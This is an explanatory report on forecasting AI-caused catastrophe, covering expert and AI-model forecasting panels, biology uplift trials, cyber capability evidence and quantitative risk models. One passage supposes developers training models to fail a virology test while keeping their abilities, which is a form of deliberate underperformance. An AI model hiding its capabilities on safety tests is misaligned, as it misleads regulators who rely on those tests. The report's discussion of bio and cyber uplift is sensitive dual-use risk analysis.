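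But an unlikely result also changes experts' other beliefs. If a model passes a test five years early, they may decide that AI is progressing faster than they thought, which would raise their risk estimate above 1.5%. They may also decide that the test was easier than they thought and is a weaker sign of real danger, which would lower the estimate. A conditional forecast made beforehand can't show which conclusion an expert will find more convincing.

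Parry and colleagues later surveyed forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, which suggests that the estimate did not simply move to 1.5% when the condition was met. The comparison is loose because the forecasters were a different group and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Even so, a regulator who had promised to act as soon as the condition came true, expecting experts to then put the risk at 1.5%, would have relied on a number that a similar panel did not support. Regulators can avoid this by asking experts again whenever a condition is met.

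*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, reaches similar probabilities using a simple model that combines historical cases with expert judgment. Suppose AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then increase from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work were similar, although the report's figures may have influenced them.

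The report converts the increase into 12,000 expected deaths a year, about ten times the minimum implied by the institute's figures, even though its added probability is smaller, at 0.85 percentage points instead of 1.2. The difference comes from severity, since 12,000 expected deaths at an added probability of 0.85% imply an average epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people. A regulator comparing the two estimates should first check how deadly an epidemic each one assumes, and then compare the probabilities.

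### Panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

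| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's headline calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for the two later dates, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twice as large. The difference in percentage points instead grows over time, from 0.92 by 2030 to 8 by 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

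Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were almost $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. For 2026, the forecasts were $25 billion and $31 billion. We will know within a year or so which was closer, though reported losses may also rise because more victims report them as awareness of AI fraud grows.

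MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* applies the Delphi method to a much wider range of harms. It reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, collected in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and help with weapons, and it fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective measures. The 18 risks overlap, so it would be wrong to combine their probabilities as if they were independent.

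The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched in September 2026, collects forecasts from AI models instead of people. At launch, the median forecast from its four models was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050.

### Why the panels disagree

| Panel | What counts as a catastrophe | Probability by 2030 |
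|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something comparable such as the collapse of democratic norms | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk (mean) |
| Institute's expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of the population | 0.3% (median) |
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of the population | 0.47% (median) |

The first figure is about 70 times the second, probably mostly because the surveys define the outcome differently. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, over 800 times the number of deaths in the MIT survey's definition. Financial losses alone could also qualify for the MIT survey's top category. During a pilot, the MIT team had to raise the financial cutoff from $10 billion because some existing harms exceeded it. The cutoff also makes a large difference within a single panel. In the institute's survey, the median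 expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

The MIT figures are also means, and in the five-expert example above the mean was more than seven times the median. The MIT experts may have been more worried than most people in the field, because they specialise in AI risks, rated only the risks they knew about, and in some cases had nominated themselves for the survey.

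Experts have given higher risk estimates than superforecasters in some studies but not in others. In the 2022 tournament, according to figures in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), biosecurity experts put the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030 at 1.22%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.25%, but there were only 14 of these experts. In the 2025 biorisk study the two groups gave similar answers. In the 2026 panel the superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance than the experts of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 70% against 62%. A regulator therefore can't use a standard discount to correct for a panel's membership and needs to recruit both kinds of forecaster.

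Panels also differ in the causes they consider. The biorisk study covers one route to disaster. The experts and superforecasters in the 2026 panel mostly expected a major harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate weaponisation lower. A regulator needs an estimate for a single route to decide on DNA screening, but can learn little from it about the total risk a model adds.

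### AI models as forecasters

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from AI models every week. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. The first group was GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. Human experts would tire of answering dozens of questions at several dates and levels of harm, but AI models don't, and the organisers can easily check whether a model's answers change when they reword a question.

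AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. For example, if capability reaches the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, risk by 2030 is 1.42 times the model's overall risk forecast. The overall forecast already allows for fast progress, so the factor would be larger if the comparison were with slow progress.

The four models' forecasts are also not fully independent. The models come from two companies whose products are the subject of the forecast, learned from much of the same text, and search the same web. AIRO's set of models also changes when a better one comes out, so the median can change without any new evidence about the risk. AIRO's figure for 2050 was 6% at launch, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes it as less than 5%. New evidence or a change in the models could explain the drop, and a regulator would need to know which one did.

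The main argument for trusting these forecasts is the models' record on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI and human forecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the test's questions ask how a data series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will change. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from these markets and websites.

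The human side of the comparison is extrapolated from forecasts that the institute last collected from superforecasters in 2024, a method that it acknowledges is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026, which suggests that it also saw the problem. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters make an objection that is more relevant to forecasts of AI catastrophe, for which data are extremely sparse. They think AI does well where data are plentiful and struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse.

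The market questions are also easier than they look, because forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that, up to August 11, 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying the price. No entrant had done reliably better, after allowing for the large number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore shows that a model can make good use of a price that already contains other people's judgment. No comparably informative price exists for an AI-caused catastrophe in 2050.

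Ordinary scores barely reflect skill with rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring applies here too. Suppose two forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.47% and 0.05%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.00002. If they give an everyday event 70% and 60%, and it does happen, their scores differ by 0.07. One such everyday question affects the ranking as much as about 3,200 questions about catastrophes that don't happen. A model could therefore reach parity even if its probability for every rare event were wrong by a factor of ten.

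Parity supports using models for the parts of a risk estimate that resemble the questions on ForecastBench, such as next year's cybercrime losses or whether a government will pass a screening law. Harford notes that AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, which we can observe and from which we may learn something about larger ones. Comparing these forecasts with what happens is probably the best way to test AIRO. If the models prove accurate over several years about AI incidents that kill a few people, we will have more reason to trust their forecasts for incidents that kill thousands, though extrapolating from there to an event that kills a tenth of humanity will still be a very large step.

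The reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the number. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast world demand for computing power. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known that laptops and game consoles would meet much of that demand. Similarly, a regulator who knows only that the risk is 0.47% doesn't know whether to spend money on laboratories, power grids or something else.

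### A conditional forecast is not a causal effect

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what would happen if a government intervened. It describes the worlds in which the condition happens to come true, and governments may be laxer in those worlds, as in the earlier example of publishing a model's weights. Suppose governments are equally likely to be lax or strict about AI over the next few years:

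| | Chance that a very capable model appears | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lax governments | 80% | 2% |
| Strict governments | 20% | 0.5% |

Suppose also that the model has no effect on attacks. If the model appears, governments are probably lax, and the chance of an attack is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%. If it doesn't appear, the chance is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%. A forecaster who knows this will correctly report that the risk is more than twice as high if the model appears. But a government that bans the model because of that difference will prevent no attacks.

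The error can also make the forecast too low. An alarming test result may persuade governments to tighten DNA screening, and forecasters who expect this will estimate a lower conditional risk than they would if defences stayed the same.

A high score on the virology test indicates danger but doesn't cause it. If developers trained their models to fail the test without changing their other abilities, the forecast's condition would not be met, but the risk would be as high as before. The forecast of 1.5% can help a regulator decide when to look more closely, but it doesn't measure how much risk a ban on high-scoring models would remove.

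The institute says its 2026 scenarios only "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. A world with rapid progress by 2030 probably also has more investment, fiercer competition between companies and perhaps more tension between countries, which could also affect the risk. Regulators also can't choose between the two scenarios, so the gap between 0.08% and 1% is not the marginal risk of any model or the benefit of any law. The biorisk study's comparison of safeguards comes closer to measuring a policy's benefit, because governments and companies could adopt those safeguards. But an expert may still imagine that a world with mandatory DNA screening also has more competent governments, and attribute the effects of that competence to the screening.

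Elicitors can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to condition on a decision, and telling them that something unrelated to the risk determined it. For example, they could ask for the risk if a court upholds a restriction on publishing a model's weights, and again if it strikes the restriction down over a procedural error. The model, the government and the attackers are then the same in both scenarios until the day of the ruling. Elicitors should also ask each forecaster to explain what happens next in each scenario. If a forecaster expects a risk of 0.5% with the restriction and 1.5% without it, but can't name anyone who would get help from the published weights that they couldn't get elsewhere, the estimate of one added percentage point has little support.

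## Checking forecasts against measured uplift

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets access to AI, so a difference between the groups is an effect of that access. Researchers can't run such a trial on epidemics, but they can run one on a single step towards an epidemic, such as practical laboratory work by people with almost no experience of it. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial of this step in the summer of 2025. Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it.

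### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked independently in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The preregistered main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, because someone trying to make a virus would need all three skills. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

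Five of the 76 people with the internet alone succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This difference is not significant, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. The interval is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38.

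The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of that size. At the lower success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

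Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence, so single tasks carry more information. The model estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the raw comparison by coincidence. For the full core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

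Applied to a baseline of 6.6%, the last interval runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 9. The earlier example question about publishing a model's weights required a gain of at least 10 points, so this result would not have met that condition.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this count overstates the evidence. Hong and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis of progress and estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat its estimate of 1.42 as a good guess and not as the trial's finding.

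### What the forecasters expected

The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues report their median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

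The trial was too small to measure the effect of AI precisely, but it was large enough to refute some of these forecasts. If 27% of such people could finish with AI, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. If 16% could, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance would be about 0.4%. The group's forecast of 12% for people without AI is more consistent with the results, since five or fewer successes among 76 would then happen about 9% of the time.

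Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but the virologists' error was mostly in overestimating novices, almost a third of whom they thought could do the work from the internet alone. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core sequence, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Which group better predicted AI's effect therefore depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. The ranking is also uncertain, because none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order held in more than three-quarters of the samples.

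### How much the result changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change for people whose median forecast for the AI group had been five times too high. They responded about as cautiously to hypothetical results in the other direction. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, and 0.7% if 25% did, compared with 5% of those using the internet alone. A fivefold uplift therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. If half the AI group succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

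A simple calculation makes sense of these numbers. Suppose a fraction s of the 0.3% comes from novices like those in the trial, and this part of the risk grows in proportion to their success rate. A fivefold uplift then gives

0.3% × (1 − s + 5s) = 0.7%

so s is one-third. The tenfold case gives 0.37, which is close. The forecasts therefore fit a view in which about a third of the risk comes from unskilled people, and the rest from trained people, states and laboratory accidents, which the question also counted. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but anyone who wants to use the 0.7% should ask them what they think the other two-thirds consists of.

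In the 2025 biorisk study, a high score on a written test raised a different panel's forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. A fivefold gain in real laboratory work is much stronger evidence of danger than a test score, yet it changed this panel's forecast less. Differences between the panels may explain some of this, but we would also expect it from people who had just seen good test scores fail to translate into laboratory success.

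The forecasters may have overcorrected toward a single noisy result from models that have since been replaced several times. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the study was 7%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, one participant is 1.3 percentage points, so that range amounts to about one participant. The median forecast for 2030 was 11%, which is also very close to the earlier result.

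### A much larger gain on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison without a laboratory. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered.

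The study found that AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. Its headline says 4.16 times, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At a baseline of 5%, the study's interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy. This range barely overlaps with the range for a typical laboratory task, which ended at 2.62.

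Better models can't explain the gap, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but the tasks were different. A model can answer a question alone, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models working alone often beat the novices they were helping.

The only set of tasks where AI made no clear difference was one where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Novices without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. Much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source. If so, the uplift would be smaller for an attacker who already has that source.

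Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI at one step in the chain and overestimated it at another. AI matched top virologists on a written test at least five years earlier than most experts in the biorisk study had expected. Forecasters of the laboratory trial expected AI to more than double success, but the measured effect was smaller. A regulator who noticed only the first error and raised every forecast to compensate would have made the second error worse. When two such estimates are multiplied, their errors partly cancel, so the final probability can look reasonable even though both estimates are wrong.

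### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people attributed the laboratory result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and can't easily get from text. If that is the obstacle, better chatbots won't remove it soon. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, identified another cause from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

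One of the core tasks began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as passing this step, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Many had ordered several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The models had frequently given wrong advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the practical part rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The lower rate had suggested that the practical work was the main difficulty.

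If a better model had given all 60 people who reached this step a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task instead of 12. This is probably an upper limit, because people who plan badly may also be worse at the practical work, and it covers only one of the three tasks. Still, it means that part of the obstacle was the kind of error that developers routinely fix, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters for novices.

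Other recent evidence suggests that the 2025 result is out of date, although none of it replaces a trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan with AI as with the internet alone. It also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The second finding is weaker evidence of uplift, because uplift depends on how many more people succeed with AI than without it, and five people in the Active Site trial succeeded without any AI.

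Written tests can fill only some of the gap between trials. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these tests no longer provide new information about the models. The recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which researchers also consider the most relevant to real risks.

Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that by late 2026 anyone can probably download a model about as capable as those in the trial. The trial therefore now measures something close to the baseline, and a regulator judging a new model would need to compare novices using that model with novices using last year's models.

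### Why trials are hard to run and to read

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The interviewees repeatedly raised the problem that a normal trial compares a fixed treatment with a fixed alternative, while with AI both keep changing. The Active Site trial had this problem in both groups. The AI group got access to GPT-5 on August 7, six weeks into the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later. To keep the other group from using AI, the researchers had to block even the AI summaries in search engines, and four of that group's 76 participants still reported using AI occasionally.

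The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, so many probably couldn't detect a moderate effect on a rare success either. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons. If alarming results are more likely to stay secret, the public record will understate uplift.

Results in a trial can also differ from what would happen outside it, in either direction. Active Site made success easier by supplying the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants couldn't ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks, and those with AI used the models less well than they could have. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on it. Both groups named YouTube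 as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that they were missing out.

More practice with AI might have changed this result, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better on the one task with enough successes to check. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

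A member of the team wrote in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a good biology benchmark, but took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often decide whether to release a model within days or weeks of finishing it, so they can't wait for a trial like this. The team member proposes running trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use in between.

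Models can improve a great deal in six months. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the company can tighten its safeguards if the next trial is alarming. The METR post acknowledges that the proposal doesn't work for irreversible releases. For open weights, the trial would have to come first, delaying the release by several months.

### The case for testing experts

Even a well-run trial of novices may test the wrong group. People who already know some biology can ask a model better questions and notice when it is wrong, so they are likely to benefit earlier. If regulators wait to act until novices succeed, trained people may already have had the same help for a year or more. Past attacks support this concern. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons work of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax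 letters of 2001.

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are many more of them. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder, a country of 300 million has 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2 on average. AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's for experts to add as much risk. That is possible, because a novice's chance of completing every step of an attack may be close to zero with or without AI. But nobody has measured the increase for either group, and the share of people who would want to try may also differ between them. The argument from timing seems stronger to me than the argument from numbers only in that a regulator wants a warning, and experts would provide it first.

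Companies have begun to shift in this direction. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic therefore now assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Its assumption about novices is cautious, because the largest public trial did not find that level of uplift.

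Anthropic ran trials of written planning for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. The gain is clear, but these trials again tested written plans rather than laboratory work. The METR post predicts that laboratory trials will be much harder with experts than with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Experts also vary more, so a trial needs either many of them or a design in which each person does similar tasks with and without AI.

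### A check from cybersecurity

Forecasts about hacking are easier to check, because attacks happen every day and security firms count them. They can also be checked against trials. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The study compares people at different levels of skill, which the Active Site trial could not do. But it ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability.

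Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for that judgement in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. A forecaster who had extended the trend for "hacking" as a whole would have underestimated exploitation and perhaps been about right on finding flaws. The review also dates quickly, as Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5, itself a successor to the preview, across the company's internal hacking tests.

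These measurements show what a model can do. Figures from the security firm VulnCheck are more useful for showing what has happened in the world. Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of these flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

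Although the share of flaws exploited held steady, attackers exploited at least 700 more than the year before, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of 50,000 is 700. If AI had mostly found obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share would have fallen towards 0.7%.

Those 700 flaws do not measure the marginal risk of AI, because attackers might have found some of them anyway, and a count gives a flaw in a little-used program the same weight as one in software that runs hospitals. Finding flaws also helps defenders if they repair them in time. But the example shows how the choice of quantity to forecast can hide an error. A forecast at the start of 2026 that the exploited share would stay at 1.4% would have been correct, but a regulator who planned for the same number of exploited flaws as in 2025 would have been unprepared for twice as many.

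## Building a risk model from capability to harm

A regulator needs a risk model to estimate the damage that AI adds from a count of exploited flaws. A risk model is an explicit chain from a capability to a harm, with a number and a range on each link. Engineers have built such models for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has probably made the most detailed public attempt for AI. In December 2025, it published a method and a first set of results, on cyberattacks.

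### The risk equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try five times a year to extort money from small companies, 12% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Without AI, the yearly loss is

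100 × 5 × 0.12 × $1 million = $60 million

The 12% is itself a product. A group might have a 40% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, then a 60% chance of locking the files before anyone notices, and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. If an AI model raises each of these chances by ten percentage points, the overall chance becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the model also raises the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage by 20% each, the loss becomes

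120 × 6 × 0.21 × $1.2 million = $181 million

This is three times the baseline, and the marginal risk is $121 million a year, although no single change looks dramatic. A trial that measured only the attackers' success rate would capture $45 million of that. The rest comes from changes a trial can't easily measure, such as more people deciding to become criminals.

The equation also shows how much a defence reduces the loss. If companies cut the chance of a break-in from 50% to 30% and the attackers' AI stays the same, the attackers' overall success rate falls to 12.6% and the loss falls to $109 million.

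### Six steps from scenario to estimate

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
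5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by repeated random sampling.

The first step is to discard most of the possible combinations of attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues started with 560 combinations and kept the ones that were realistic, had often happened before, or seemed likely to change with AI.

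In the second step, the modeller has to decide how finely to divide an attack. Short, specific steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a modeller who spells out one route into a network leaves out the others. Two experts may also picture different ways of doing the same step, in which case the product of their estimates does not correspond to any real attack.

To test whether expert review catches errors in the baseline, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, although they tested only one reviewer.

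The fifth step has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has data on how many more criminals appear when a model's benchmark score rises, so experts have to estimate the relationship using their judgment. They take about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then give a best guess and a range for every factor. A single scenario with ten factors requires 50 estimates from each expert, which can take up to a month of part-time work.

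The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution for the yearly harm.

### How the range widens

The $181 million in the example is only a central estimate. Suppose each of the four factors has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its central value. The range for the total then depends on whether the errors are related.

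| Errors in the four factors | 90% range for the yearly loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | $181 million | $181 million |
| Independent | $45 million to $726 million | $259 million |
| All in the same direction | $11 million to $2.9 billion | $751 million |

When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the total is uncertain by a factor of four in each direction. If an expert who overestimates one factor overestimates all of them by as much, the errors don't cancel and the total is uncertain by a factor of 16. The wider spread also raises the mean, because the highest totals are much further from the centre than the lowest ones. A regulator who asks for the expected loss could get $259 million or $751 million from the same estimates of each factor, depending on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

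The central estimate is that AI triples the loss, but it might add nothing. Even if the errors were independent and we knew the $60 million baseline exactly, there would be about a one in ten chance that the loss with AI is below the baseline.

SaferAI's sampling preserves some of the correlation between errors, because each draw takes all its values from the same expert. But it leaves out real-world relationships between the factors, such as that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

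The ranges also describe uncertainty about averages. One attack that shut down a large cloud provider might cost more than thousands of ordinary attacks combined, and experts can't easily account for such an attack when they estimate the average damage. Murray and colleagues therefore think their method probably understates the total, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

### What nine models of cyberattacks found

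*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. It compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, and then with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved so much since then that the second comparison is probably more relevant now.

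In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss, and the hypothetical model raised it much further. No single factor dominated, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in phishing by amateurs. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that result depends almost entirely on general beliefs about how well AI writes emails rather than on the indicators.

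In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. One reason given was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is that a narrower range of estimates can lower the mean loss even when the median stays the same. Suppose the baseline loss has a median of $100 million and a 90% range from $25 million to $400 million, which gives a mean of about $143 million. If the estimates with AI have the same median but almost no range, the mean falls to $100 million. The calculated risk would then be 30% lower with AI, although nobody had predicted any improvement. Murray and colleagues observed this narrowing in both scenarios, and it may also have lowered the risk estimates in some of the other seven.

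The narrow ranges came from experts simulated by AI. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 people SaferAI approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

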